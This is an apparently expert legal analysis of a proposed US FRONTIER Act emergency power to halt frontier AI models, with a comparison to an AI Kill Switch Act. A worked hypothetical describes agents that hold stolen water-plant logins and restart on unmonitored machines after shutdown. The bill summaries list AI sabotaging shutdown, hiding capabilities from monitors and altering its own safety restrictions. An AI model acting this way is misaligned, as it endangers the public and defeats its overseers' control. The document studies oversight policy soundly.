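- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or a user.

The single-incident rule excludes harm that is spread across many incidents. If criminals used a model in 10,000 separate frauds and stole a total of $3 billion, none of the frauds would come near the $1 billion threshold. Property includes intangible property, so the loss of trade secrets could count towards the threshold, but a fall in a company's share price could not.

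The Act also excludes information available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A company could therefore defend a model that repeats a chemistry textbook, but this exclusion would not help it if the only other source was a competitor's chatbot. That limit would have mattered in June, when Anthropic argued that GPT-5.5 and other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic could also have cited the weapons category, which covers only help that is "not publicly available" and does not repeat the words about foundation models. A judge would have to decide whether a rival's chatbot makes help publicly available. If it does, the first company to release a dangerous ability protects every company that follows; otherwise, the Secretary could halt one company's model for an ability that several others already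 sell.

The definition also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government." If an intelligence agency lawfully used a model to break into a foreign network, the Secretary could not cite the damage the agency might do as grounds for halting the model. But the exclusion doesn't cover every model the government uses. If the same model seemed likely to escape its developer's control, the Secretary could still order the company to stop running it, and the agency might lose access too. A company training a model under a military contract would be a harder case, since its lawyers could argue that the training is itself a government activity.

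Neither definition sets a numerical threshold for how likely the disaster must be. "Material" presumably rules out a negligible chance, but one official could draw the line at one in ten and another at one in a thousand. The Secretary would not have to weigh the model's benefits before issuing an emergency order, so a model that hospitals depend on would face the same test as one that nobody uses. Private assessors would have to weigh those benefits, because the Act treats protection as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Transportation also has to consider customers' supply before shutting a pipeline.

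### A present risk of a distant harm

The word "present" describes the risk, not the harm. Suppose a company's tests suggest that its model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Only trusted staff use the model, and the company plans to release it in 18 months. Nobody is likely to die from it soon, but the risk that its development will end in mass deaths arguably exists today, so on a literal reading the Secretary could stop development immediately.

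The company's lawyers could reasonably reply that the literal reading makes nearly every catastrophic risk imminent, because almost any foreseeable risk exists now. The drafters would then have had no reason to define the two separately. Large developers would also have to send the department an assessment of the catastrophic risks from their internal use, normally every three months, and it would be odd if every risk in those reports were already grounds for a halt.

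Judges also sometimes let a term's ordinary meaning limit its statutory definition. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door knob, car and mailbox, hoping to give her a rash. The Supreme Court refused to call this the use of a "chemical weapon", even though the definition literally covered it.

The Secretary's lawyers could answer that "or" normally separates two different things, so if an impending risk is one about to arise, a present risk must be one that already exists, even if the harm is distant. They could add that officials sometimes have to act well before a disaster to prevent it. The appeals court in Washington accepted this point in September, giving the example of a deteriorating nuclear plant.

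A court would probably want evidence that the harm was near or that waiting would lose the chance to prevent it. But judges would have to decide how near the harm must be, and companies would not know the answer until someone had litigated it. Congress could settle this in advance by adapting the pipeline definition, which requires that the harm be substantially likely to occur before a slower proceeding could finish.

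### Provisional orders, then final ones

The Secretary would always have to start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the company's activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the company notice and opportunities to fix the problem and to be heard, unless the Secretary determines that the danger is too close to allow them. In that case, the Secretary must serve the order with a written explanation of that determination and promptly afterwards give the company an opportunity to fix the problem.

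The FRONTIER Act sets no minimum notice period. A Secretary who gave 90 minutes' notice, as officials did in June according to a source at Anthropic, could claim to have met the requirement. The company would then have to argue that an opportunity to fix a model means enough time to fix it.

A provisional order lasts 45 days. To keep the restrictions in force longer, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, and can do so only after the company has had its hearing or let the time for requesting one pass. A final order also requires a full finding, with a written statement of the facts and the principal reasons. If the Secretary misses the deadline, the restrictions end, and a second provisional order against much the same activity would need materially different facts. This is stricter than the 30-day limit for railways and pipelines, which the Secretary of Transportation can get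 around by acting alone.

The Secretary can renew a final order as often as the facts allow, for up to 90 days at a time. Each renewal requires a new finding based on current conditions, which makes it harder to renew an order out of habit. But the same official who issued the order would judge whether the facts still supported it, and the Energy Department's orders for the Campbell coal plant show how long a series of 90-day orders can run.

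The Secretary may also need a technical assessment before making a full finding. If the Secretary has published methods that bear on the question, such as a standard test of whether a model helps amateurs make pathogens, the department must apply them to the company's activity and attach the results. But the Act does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, and if none were published, the department would not have to do an assessment. Officials who wanted more discretion would therefore have a reason not to publish any. Congress could remove that incentive by setting a deadline for publishing the methods.

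The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security before issuing an order and when deciding whether to lift one, but can act over the Under Secretary's objection. Section 8 does not require the Secretary to consult the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose staff test models.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary written shortly after the bill's introduction, points out that the Secretary is not required to act on a warning. An AI company's employees would have no equivalent of rail workers' right to sue over a failure to issue an order.

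### What an order could reach

The emergency power has no revenue or spending floor, so a start-up that had trained one sufficiently large model and sold nothing could receive an order. The heaviest auditing duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the number of such developers at roughly five. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, described the bill as covering "only" the handful of companies with the most powerful models, which fits those auditing duties but not the emergency power.

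An order could cover all of a company's work with a model or only a small part of it. The Secretary could restrict particular people, purposes or means of access, and could make a restriction depend on whether the company has certain safeguards in place. In June, for example, a Secretary with this power could have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 running for everyone, regardless of nationality, once it blocked the technique in Amazon's report.

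An order binds the developer, its affiliates, and the successors and assigns of both. It also binds anyone who knows about the order and helps the developer do what the order forbids. A cloud provider that received a copy of the order and kept running the halted model would probably be violating it. A thief who stole the weights, or a stranger who downloaded them before the order was issued, would not be bound because they would not be acting together with the developer.

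Companies usually count as affiliates if one controls the other directly or through an intermediary, but the FRONTIER Act's definition mentions only control through an intermediary. A subsidiary that a developer owns directly might therefore not be an affiliate, though one it owns through a holding company would be. This gap may not matter much, because an order would still bind a subsidiary that knew about it and helped the developer break it.

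Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the halted model. The bill lists several kinds of modification, including further training, storing the weights with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper machines, deleting some of the weights, and merging the model with another. Without this rule, a company could change a model slightly and claim that the order no longer covered it.

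The order also extends to any later model trained "in substantial part" on the halted model's outputs, weights or internal representations (the patterns of numbers it produces while working). Developers often train new models on text that older ones have written, so an order against one model could disrupt a company's plans for the next. The order covers later models of any size, so a company could not avoid it by using the halted model's answers to train a much smaller one, even if the smaller model took too little computing to count as a frontier model.

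The rule covers models "developed after service of the order", but it is unclear whether that includes a model partway through training when the order arrives. The rule also does not cover a successor whose training code the halted model wrote, unless the company also trained the successor on the halted model's outputs. Yet speeding up research in this way is one of the main reasons to worry about internal use.

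### Gaps in the power

The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" but not "internal use", and elsewhere it refers to models that developers "internally utilize" and to "internally deployed models". Lawyers could argue over whether these terms mean the same thing. Employees who ask a model to write code are clearly using it internally. It is less clear whether the term covers use by a contractor in another country, or by an outside laboratory testing the model at the company's request. The laboratory's test is not deployment under the bill, but the Secretary could perhaps treat it as part of the model's development. An order could avoid most of these arguments by describing the forbidden activity in plain terms instead of relying on the term "internal use".

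The definition of catastrophic risk mentions storage, but storage is not among the activities that the Secretary can suspend. The Secretary can partly fill this gap by making restrictions depend on security measures. For example, the Secretary could forbid a company's staff to use a model until the company had moved its weights to a secure system, provided that using the model in its present condition was part of the danger. If the company had stopped using the model and only kept the weights on a poorly protected server, the Secretary would have no activity to suspend.

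The computing threshold may cause more trouble over time, because the Under Secretary must review it at least every two years but can only raise it. The bill directs the Under Secretary to choose the level that best captures dangerous models, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. But greater efficiency lets developers get the same abilities from less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If a future model needed only 5 × 10^25 operations to become dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law before the Secretary could halt it, unless an order against an earlier model already covered it. *Congress moves at tech pace* recommends allowing decreases instead of increases. Allowing both would be better still, because some large models may turn out to be harmless.

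Whether the Act covers an unfinished model could also be disputed. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model halfway through its first training run may not yet qualify. The Secretary's lawyers would reply that a company can be developing a frontier model before it has finished one, and that the definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only "initiated" the training. That is probably the better reading, since otherwise the Secretary could not stop development until much of it was over.

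### Lifting an order and telling people about it

The Secretary must lift an order, in whole or in part, once either the company has met the order's conditions or the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. A company can apply to have an order lifted at any time, and the Secretary must decide within 14 days and give reasons in writing. If the first application fails, the Secretary can summarily reject later ones unless they rest substantially on new facts.

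Section 8 lets the Secretary choose a narrow restriction but does not expressly require one, whereas a pipeline order can go only as far as needed to address the hazard. However, the Secretary's duty to lift part of an order gives companies some protection against overly broad ones. If the Secretary stops everything when a smaller restriction would have removed the imminent risk, the company can apply the same day to have the rest lifted. The Secretary would have to agree, though the company might wait two weeks for the answer.

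The Secretary must give the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and both chambers' Judiciary Committees a copy of every order within three days, along with its basis and any technical assessment. When an order ends, the Secretary has seven days to tell the committees and explain why. The Secretary must also report to them twice a year on how the department has used the power.

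The public would learn less, because the Secretary has to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders or refusals to lift one. Published documents can be redacted for reasons such as trade secrets and national security. Customers would notice within minutes if an order stopped a popular product, but an order stopping internal use could begin and end within 45 days without anyone outside the company and the government hearing of it. Section 8 does not forbid the company to disclose an order, but a company with an embarrassing problem may prefer not to. The department has good reason to withhold details of an unrepaired flaw, though it could do so and still announce that it had issued an order.

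### A worked order

Larkfield AI, an invented company, has trained a model called L7 with 3 × 10^26 operations but has not released it. Four thousand copies of L7 run as agents on the company's network, writing code and running experiments. Since January, the company has also been training a successor, L8, largely on text generated by L7.

In late February, Larkfield discovers that several hundred agents have been sharing stolen logins. Some of the logins give access to the chemical-dosing controls at 11 water plants, which serve 600,000 people. No agent has sent a command to a plant, but a few have practised on a copy of the control software. Larkfield reports this to the Commerce Department.

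A wrong dose at one plant could seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, and an agent that caused it without human oversight would probably have carried out a cyberattack. It makes sense for the Secretary to impose only a narrow restriction if Larkfield's staff can stop its agents at will. The case for a full halt is much stronger if staff have tried twice to shut the agents down and some have restarted on unmonitored machines.

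The table drafts a provisional order for each situation, using the seven items that section 8 requires.

| Required item | Narrow restriction | Full halt |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and model | Larkfield AI; L7 | Larkfield AI; L7 and L8 |
| Where the risk comes from | Unsupervised agents with internet access hold logins for water-plant controls | The same, and agents have twice restarted after staff stopped them |
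| Preliminary basis | Larkfield's report and its agents' logs | The same, plus records of both failed shutdowns and evidence that L8 behaves similarly |
| Restriction | No L7 or L8 agent may reach the internet or hold outside logins; staff may keep using L7 on an isolated network and training L8 | Larkfield must stop all training, use and release of both models, except that ten named employees may test them on machines with no network connection |
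| Timeline | Cut the connections within 6 hours and confirm in writing within 48 | Stop every copy within 2 hours and list the machines searched within 24 |
| Conditions for lifting the order | The plants have changed their logins, and an outside tester sees no attempt at unauthorized access in 1,000 trial tasks | The same, and staff stop every copy within five minutes in three unannounced drills |
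| How Larkfield could fix the problem | Block messages between agents and monitor their actions live | The same, and rebuild the system that starts and stops agents |

Before ordering the narrow restriction, the Secretary could call Larkfield on the morning of 1 March and give it until evening to cut the connections itself. If Larkfield did so and could prove it, the department might not need an order. The Secretary could reasonably order the full halt without notice, because the agents might use the logins while the Secretary and Larkfield talked.

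The automatic rule on later models might not cover L8, because its training began before the order. The narrow restriction therefore mentions L8's agents, since Larkfield could otherwise move the same work to L8. The Secretary would need some evidence about L8 to justify restricting its agents, and considerably more to stop its training. If Larkfield had barely begun training L8, its lawyers could also argue that it was not yet a frontier model.

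The full halt needs its exception for ten employees because Larkfield could not satisfy the conditions without running its models. Larkfield's strongest objection would be that its agents collected passwords only to finish their tasks faster, much as OpenAI's agents did in July, and that many steps separate a stolen login from 50 injured people. The department's best answer would be to point to the practice runs on the control software.

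Suppose the Secretary served the full halt on 1 March. The four committees would receive the order by 4 March. If Larkfield applied on 8 March to have it lifted, the Secretary would have to answer by 22 March. The order would lapse on 15 April at the latest, giving the department about six weeks to turn its preliminary basis into a full finding. A final order issued on 10 April would run until 9 July and would be the first order the Secretary had to publish.

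### Penalties

A company that disobeyed an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. If Larkfield ignored the halt from 1 March to 9 July, it could owe $1.3 billion, or more if a court counted the use of L7 and the training of L8 as separate violations. The Attorney General could also ask the federal district court in Washington to enforce the order. Once the government showed that a company had broken the order or was about to, the judge would have to issue an injunction, without the usual proof of irreparable harm.

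The civil penalty does not depend on intent, so Larkfield might have to pay it even if the agents restarted themselves while its engineers were trying to stop them. A judge could set the amount well below the maximum.

Under section 8, a person who wilfully broke an order could be fined up to $1 million per violation, imprisoned for up to ten years, or both. "Wilfully" usually means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. An engineer who overlooked one copy of L7 on an old server would not normally be guilty, but an executive who told staff to keep the agents running would be, because the offence includes directing or inducing someone else to break an order. The Senate's 2024 bill also had criminal penalties, with the same maximum prison term, although *Congress moves at tech pace* calls them a first for frontier-AI bills.

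## Hearings and appeals under the FRONTIER Act

A company that received a provisional order could ask the Secretary to hold a hearing or to lift the order. Except to bring some constitutional claims, it could not go to court until the Secretary issued a final order, which might take 45 days. If the Secretary never issued a final order, a judge might never rule on the case.

### The hearing

Under section 8(j) of the July U.S. House text, a company has 10 days after receiving a provisional order to apply for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the application. The Secretary can choose a hearing officer to run the hearing. The officer needs no particular qualifications and could be someone who helped prepare the order.

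The Secretary must show the company "all information on which the Secretary relied". For Larkfield, the hypothetical company whose agents had collected logins for water plants, this would mostly be its own report and logs. The right to see this information matters more when the evidence comes from someone else. In June, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

But if one government laboratory found a model dangerous and another found it harmless, the Secretary could rely on the first laboratory's report and withhold the second's. Since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors have had to hand over evidence that helps the defendant, and Congress could impose the same duty on the Secretary with little added burden.

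The Secretary has the burden of proof, but it is light. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes it as the burden of "justifying the order", but the bill only requires the Secretary to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but it has a settled meaning in federal contracting, where an agency can suspend a contractor on adequate evidence of wrongdoing. There it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is more than a suspicion but much less than proof. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington compared this standard to the probable cause that police need for an arrest.

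If judges read the FRONTIER Act the same way, the Secretary could win a hearing even if the evidence was evenly balanced. One credible test showing that a model helps amateurs make pathogens might be enough, even if the company produced an equally credible test showing that it doesn't. This standard is defensible for an order lasting a few weeks, since officials will rarely have better evidence in the first days of an emergency.

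The later stages are harder to defend. The right to a hearing applies only to provisional orders, so a company gets no hearing when the Secretary renews a final order for another 90 days. The Secretary therefore bears the burden of proof only once, when the evidence is newest and the standard is lowest. After that, the company must prove in court that the Secretary acted unlawfully.

### The request to lift an order

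A company can also apply for rescission, which means asking the Secretary to lift all or part of the order. The Secretary must answer within 14 days, less than half the time allowed for a hearing. The company can apply for rescission and request a hearing on the same day.

A hearing is the better route for a company that thinks the Secretary was wrong from the start. A company that accepts there was a fault but has since fixed it should apply for rescission instead, because the evidence at a hearing could still support the original order.

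Applying early carries some risk. The bill does not give the company access to the Secretary's evidence at this stage or put the burden on the Secretary, and after a refusal, any later application needs substantially new facts. Larkfield would do better to wait a week for an outside tester's results than to apply on the first evening with a half-tested repair, unless it only wanted to learn what the Secretary found unconvincing.

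The company might argue that a refusal to lift the order is a separate decision that it can challenge in court immediately. The government would respond, probably successfully, that overturning the refusal would suspend a provisional order, which the bill forbids courts from doing at that point.

### Three calendars

Suppose Larkfield receives its provisional order on 1 March, which is day 0, and applies for a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed. The Secretary may take until day 40 to decide. If the Secretary upholds the order that day, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses on day 45. A final order issued at the last moment would run until about day 135, in mid-July.

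If Larkfield applies on day 1, the decision is due by day 31. A provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision, so a decision on day 31 would end this one on day 38 unless the Secretary had issued a final order by then. Applying nine days earlier makes the provisional order's latest end date a week earlier.

However, the seven days begin only when the Secretary decides. A Secretary who ignored the day-31 deadline and ruled on day 43 could keep the order in force until day 45, a week longer than one who obeyed it. Larkfield could ask a judge to compel a decision, but the order would probably lapse before the judge acted. The Secretary could not delay much further, because there can be no final order until the hearing decision is out.

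Third, Larkfield could skip the hearing. The Secretary could then issue a final order as early as day 11, and Larkfield could sue the same day, possibly a month earlier than if it had asked for a hearing. This might appeal to a company with a strong legal argument and little hope of persuading the Secretary. But the Secretary would have no reason to hurry, since the provisional order would stay in force until day 45. Larkfield would also give up its right to see the evidence. And because a judge normally considers only the material the agency had in front of it, a company that skips the hearing should at least send the department its own test results.

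| | Applies on day 1 | Applies on day 10 | Never applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing decision due | Day 31 | Day 40 | No hearing |
| Provisional order lapses if there is no final order | Day 38, or up to day 45 if the decision is late | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Earliest final order | Once the Secretary has decided the hearing | Once the Secretary has decided the hearing | Day 11 |
| Latest end of the first final order | About day 128, or day 135 if the decision is late | About day 135 | About day 135 |

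In all three cases, an application for rescission made on day 1 would bring an answer by day 15.

### Going to court

After a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., the only court that can hear an ordinary challenge. The judge must set a schedule within 10 days and move as fast as possible, but has no deadline for ruling. If Larkfield sued on day 45 and got its schedule on day 55, the judge would have about 80 days to rule before the order expired.

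Courts can work that fast. President Truman seized the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. But that case was about the president's legal powers. A judge reviewing a halt order would also have to understand the tests of the model, and the two sides would probably disagree about what the results meant.

The judge would apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, so Larkfield could not win just by showing that another official might have decided differently. Its best chance might be to argue about what the law means, because judges no longer defer to agencies on that. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) predicts that courts will decide for themselves whether an emergency under the Federal Power Act is genuine. A court could also decide for itself how near a disaster must be before the risk is "present or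 impending", while still deferring to the Secretary's interpretation of a test's results.

The challengers in the power-plant case could cite a regulation the Energy Department had adopted long before, which defined an emergency as an unexpected shortage of electricity. When it adopted the rule, the department also said that its emergency power was no substitute for prudent planning by utilities. An AI company might have no such earlier commitment to hold the Secretary to, because the FRONTIER Act does not require Commerce to write any rules about emergency orders.

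Suing does not suspend the order. Normally a judge can suspend, or "stay", an order if the challenger will probably win and would suffer serious harm in the meantime. Under section 8(k), the court can stay a final order only if it "determines" that the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Read literally, this prevents a judge from suspending the order for a month while considering the case, even if the judge thinks Larkfield has a 70% chance of winning and would go bankrupt while waiting. Larkfield's lawyers would argue that a judge can make a preliminary determination, as judges do in other stay decisions. If that argument failed, Larkfield would have to win the whole case to get any relief.

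Either side then has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. That is half the usual time in a case against the federal government. The bill provides for an appeal from a "final judgment", and it is unclear whether a company could also immediately appeal a refusal to grant a stay, as it often can in other cases.

Judges sometimes decide a lawsuit over an expired order if the government is likely to issue another and each order expires too soon for a court to rule on it in time. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the first Campbell coal-plant order more than a year after it expired. A renewal counts as a new final order, so a company can challenge the renewal even if it did not challenge the original.

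### Provisional orders that no court can review

A company whose provisional order lapses without a final order can challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds. Section 8(k)(1) bars courts from reviewing, suspending or setting aside a provisional order on any other grounds until the Secretary has issued a final one. A judge can then consider whether both orders were lawful. Trahan's summary mentions "exclusive judicial review" in Washington but not this limit.

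A Secretary could take advantage of this. Suppose the evidence against Larkfield is weak, and the Secretary's lawyers warn that a final order would probably lose in court. The Secretary could leave the provisional order in place for 45 days and then let it lapse. Larkfield would have lost half a quarter's revenue, and no judge would have seen the evidence. The bill's limit on repeating a provisional order would not help much, because no court could enforce that limit either until a final order existed.

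The bill may contain a way around its ban on reviewing provisional orders, probably by accident. Section 8(l) makes the emergency power the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction that does not follow section 8 is unenforceable, and the developer can sue. Larkfield could argue that a provisional order issued without the required notice violated section 8, and sue at once. The government would reply that section 8(l) deals with officials who use some other law, and that the more specific ban should prevail. The government's reading is more natural, but the drafters could prevent a lawsuit about it by adding one sentence.

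### The June order under these rules

The bill's deadlines would make little difference in a short case like the order against Anthropic, which lasted 18 days. If Lutnick's letter of 12 June had been a provisional order and Anthropic had applied for a hearing the next day, the decision would have been due on 13 July, but Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. Within the 18 days, the bill could have required him to rule only on a request for rescission. If Anthropic had made that request on the evening of the shutdown, he would have had to answer by 26 June, the day he in fact allowed some customers to use Mythos 5 again.

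Anthropic would still have been better off in some ways. Lutnick would have had to explain what the danger was and what would end the order. If Anthropic had requested a hearing, he would also have had to prepare to defend his evidence, and the company could have presented its finding that GPT-5.5 and other models identified the same software flaws. Knowing that a hearing was coming might have made officials more careful, even if the talks ended before it took place.

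On access to the courts, however, the bill would have been worse than existing law. In June a company could sue Commerce for exceeding its powers under the export statute, as Legion LegalTech did. Under the FRONTIER Act, the court would have had to dismiss that suit, because Lutnick never needed to issue a final order. Legion could not have asked for a hearing either, since only the developer can. Its position would improve after a final order, because the bill does not say that only developers can bring ordinary challenges, and a customer that could prove its losses would have a fair case for being allowed to sue.

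### What the Supreme Court has allowed

Congress can make people wait before they challenge an order in court and can choose which court hears them. The strongest precedent for the bill is *Yakus v. United States* (1944). During the Second World War, Congress let a federal official set maximum prices. Anyone who objected to a price had 60 days to protest to the official and could then appeal to a special court, which could not suspend the price while it considered the case. Albert Yakus, who sold beef in Massachusetts, ignored this procedure and charged more than the maximum. The law did not let the court at his criminal trial consider his argument that the price regulation was invalid. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, holding that Congress could require people to obey a price regulation while they challenged it, because letting them charge more in the meantime might cause ruinous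 inflation.

Like that scheme, the FRONTIER Act makes a stay very hard to get and forbids a company to dispute the validity of a final order when the government sues to enforce it. A company that disobeyed a final order and challenged it only when sued would therefore probably lose. But *Yakus* was a wartime case, and the majority relied on Yakus having been able to challenge the price and choosing not to. Someone who received a provisional order that later lapsed would never have been able to challenge it in court.

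*Thunder Basin Coal v. Reich* (1994) supports the bill in much the same way. A Wyoming coal company objected to a rule about displaying the names of its miners' representatives, and sued in district court before mine inspectors could penalize it. The Supreme Court said the company had to go through the mine safety commission first, partly because a court of appeals could later give its objections a meaningful hearing, and partly because the company would not have to pay any penalty until the commission and the court had reviewed it. The ruling makes the 45-day wait easy to defend when a final order follows, but it does not support a scheme in which the review never happens.

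The bill's exception for constitutional claims reflects a more recent case, *Axon v. FTC* (2023), in which a maker of police body cameras argued that the Federal Trade Commission's internal judges were unconstitutionally protected from dismissal. The Supreme Court let the company sue directly in district court because a later victory could not undo the injury of facing an illegitimate proceeding. The bill similarly lets courts hear claims that section 8, or "the structure or authority of the Secretary", violates the Constitution.

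That wording clearly covers a challenge to the law itself, but less clearly covers a challenge to what the Secretary did in one case. Suppose a company believed that the Secretary had halted its model to punish it for criticizing the president. It would be challenging the Secretary's use of section 8, not the section itself. A judge would probably read the exception broadly, because in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress had clearly intended that. A complaint that the Secretary had misread the statute would almost certainly have to wait.

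*McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) concerns what a defendant can argue once sued. A medical practice had sued a company over unwanted faxed advertisements. During the case, the Federal Communications Commission decided that the relevant law did not cover faxes received through an online service. The lower courts thought they had to accept this, because Congress had given the courts of appeals exclusive power to determine the validity of the commission's orders. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding by six votes to three that a district court can decide for itself whether an agency has read the law correctly, unless Congress has expressly barred this in enforcement cases.

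The FRONTIER Act expressly takes it away for final orders but not for provisional ones. Suppose Larkfield disobeyed a provisional order, the order lapsed, and the Attorney General then sued for penalties of up to $10 million a day. Larkfield could cite *McLaughlin* to argue that the judge must consider whether the order was lawful. The government would cite the general ban on reviewing provisional orders before a final order is issued. Larkfield would have the better argument, particularly if the government brought criminal charges. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Court held that an agency's decision cannot play a critical part in a criminal conviction unless the defendant has had some meaningful review of it. Still, a company should not have to risk its executives' freedom to find out whether it can challenge the order.

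### Letting a court in earlier

The most direct fix would be to let a company sue as soon as it received a provisional order, and have the court apply the ordinary test for a stay. A judge could then suspend a baseless order within days, even if the Secretary planned to let it lapse. But the judge would have to rule on a limited record and might return a dangerous model to service. Commerce would also need the same few experts to defend the lawsuit and prepare for the hearing, which could delay the hearing.

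A more modest change would let a company sue over a provisional order after it had lapsed. The order would already be over, so the lawsuit would not return any model to service or increase the danger to the public. A ruling that the order was unlawful would not make up for the company's lost sales. But a Secretary who expected to defend the order in court would have less reason to issue a weak one, and the next company would learn what the law means. If Congress changed only one thing about these appeals, this would be a good choice.

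### Taking the hearing away from the Secretary

A Secretary who orders a halt will find it hard to admit four weeks later that it was a mistake, especially if the order has angered foreign governments or lowered share prices. An independent reviewer would have less reason to defend the order. The National Transportation Safety Board hears appeals from pilots and airlines, and a commission separate from the Department of Labor hears appeals about mines.

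A new board for AI would take time to set up and might then have no cases for years. Few people understand frontier models well enough to judge the evidence, and many of them work for the developers or receive funding from them. Borrowing judges from another agency would be cheaper. Commerce already uses Coast Guard administrative law judges for some cases against companies accused of breaking export rules. These judges know how to run a fair hearing, but they would need technical advisers for a dispute about AI.

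An independent reviewer reduces wrongful halts but also allows some wrongful restarts, because reviewers make mistakes too. Congress could limit the harm from these mistakes by making early decisions reversible. For example, a reviewer could let a company resume serving customers from its own computers, where the Secretary could stop it again, but not let it publish the model's weights until the case was over.

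### A decision within days

Thirty days is a long time for a popular product to be switched off. If Anthropic had applied on 13 June to an independent reviewer with a five-day deadline, it would have had a ruling by 18 June, 12 days before the controls ended. Airlines and pilots can already get a ruling within five days on whether an emergency exists.

The reviewer might get the answer wrong, though. On 18 June, the British government's researchers had made progress towards a general way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic had not yet released its improved classifier. If the Secretary had to prove the danger fully by day five, the reviewer would lift the halt on some models that later tests showed to be dangerous. But the hearing would achieve very little if the reviewer trusted the Secretary because there was no time for tests.

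It would help to have the reviewer decide within five days only whether the order could wait for the full hearing, and perhaps whether a narrower restriction would be enough until then. The full hearing would still follow within 30 days. A company facing a plainly exaggerated claim would lose about a week, while a company with a hard technical dispute would wait as long as under the bill. The department would have to prepare for two proceedings in a month, which might make officials reluctant to issue orders in doubtful cases, some of which would be real emergencies.

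### Secret evidence

The Secretary may learn from an intelligence agency that a foreign government has stolen a model or is about to use it in an attack. The bill lets the Secretary send Congress a classified annex, but it has no similar provision for classified evidence at the hearing. Read literally, the bill would require the Secretary to show the company all the classified information behind the order. The intelligence agencies would object, and the Secretary might leave out the best evidence or claim to have relied on something else.

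The Constitution probably gives the company fewer procedural rights than the bill does. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it, but not the classified evidence.

Lawyers with security clearances could examine the secret evidence on the company's behalf. British courts use such lawyers, called "special advocates", and generally forbid them to discuss the case with the client once they have seen the secret material. That restriction would cause problems in an AI case, because a lawyer would need an engineer's help to judge whether a claim that a model can disable a power grid is plausible. Congress could let the company nominate an engineer with a security clearance as well.

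A new clearance can take months, so this would work within a 30-day hearing only if the lawyers and engineers already had one. Developers with defence contracts may employ such people, but a start-up probably would not. The government could limit the delay by maintaining a list of cleared lawyers for start-ups to use. The main drawback is a greater chance of leaks.

### More proof at each renewal

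Federal contracting already uses a rising standard of proof. An agency can suspend a contractor temporarily on adequate evidence, but to bar the contractor for years it needs a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that its allegations are more likely than not to be true. Halt orders could follow the same pattern, with adequate evidence for the first 45 days, a preponderance for a final order, and clear and convincing evidence (about 75% certainty, according to some lawyers) for renewals. The Secretary would have to meet this higher standard at a hearing, which the bill does not currently require for renewals.

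The Secretary has to show only that there is a material risk, which might be a one-in-twenty chance of mass deaths, rather than that a disaster is more likely than not. A higher standard of proof would require more certainty that this risk was real. If the evidence made it 60% likely that the risk was real, the Secretary could issue a final order but could not renew it.

A rising standard would make it much harder to keep renewing a doubtful order for 90 days at a time, and after four months of studying a model, officials should know more than they did on the first day. But some dangers remain uncertain, and the law would then require lifting the order on a model with a 60% chance of being extremely dangerous, purely because nobody had settled the question.

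The company might also be the reason nobody had run the tests that would resolve the dispute. It has the model, the records and most of the people who understand them, so it could answer the department's questions slowly and wait for the standard to rise. The Secretary should therefore be able to keep an order in force on the lower standard for as long as the company refuses to allow those tests.

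## Competing proposals from July to December 2026

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security, instead of Commerce, stop a model, and only after an incident had occurred.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the sponsor's draft of 13 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and agencies defend themselves against hackers. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and then determine that one of these incidents had happened:

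- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights.

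Only the type of incident involving deaths or damage requires any harm. Homeland Security could therefore act against a deceptive model that had not yet hurt anyone, whereas the Secretary of Commerce would have to find an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The definition of loss of control is broad enough to cover a model that cheats on a coding task, because the model is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. But any order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which ought to prevent a shutdown over something so minor.

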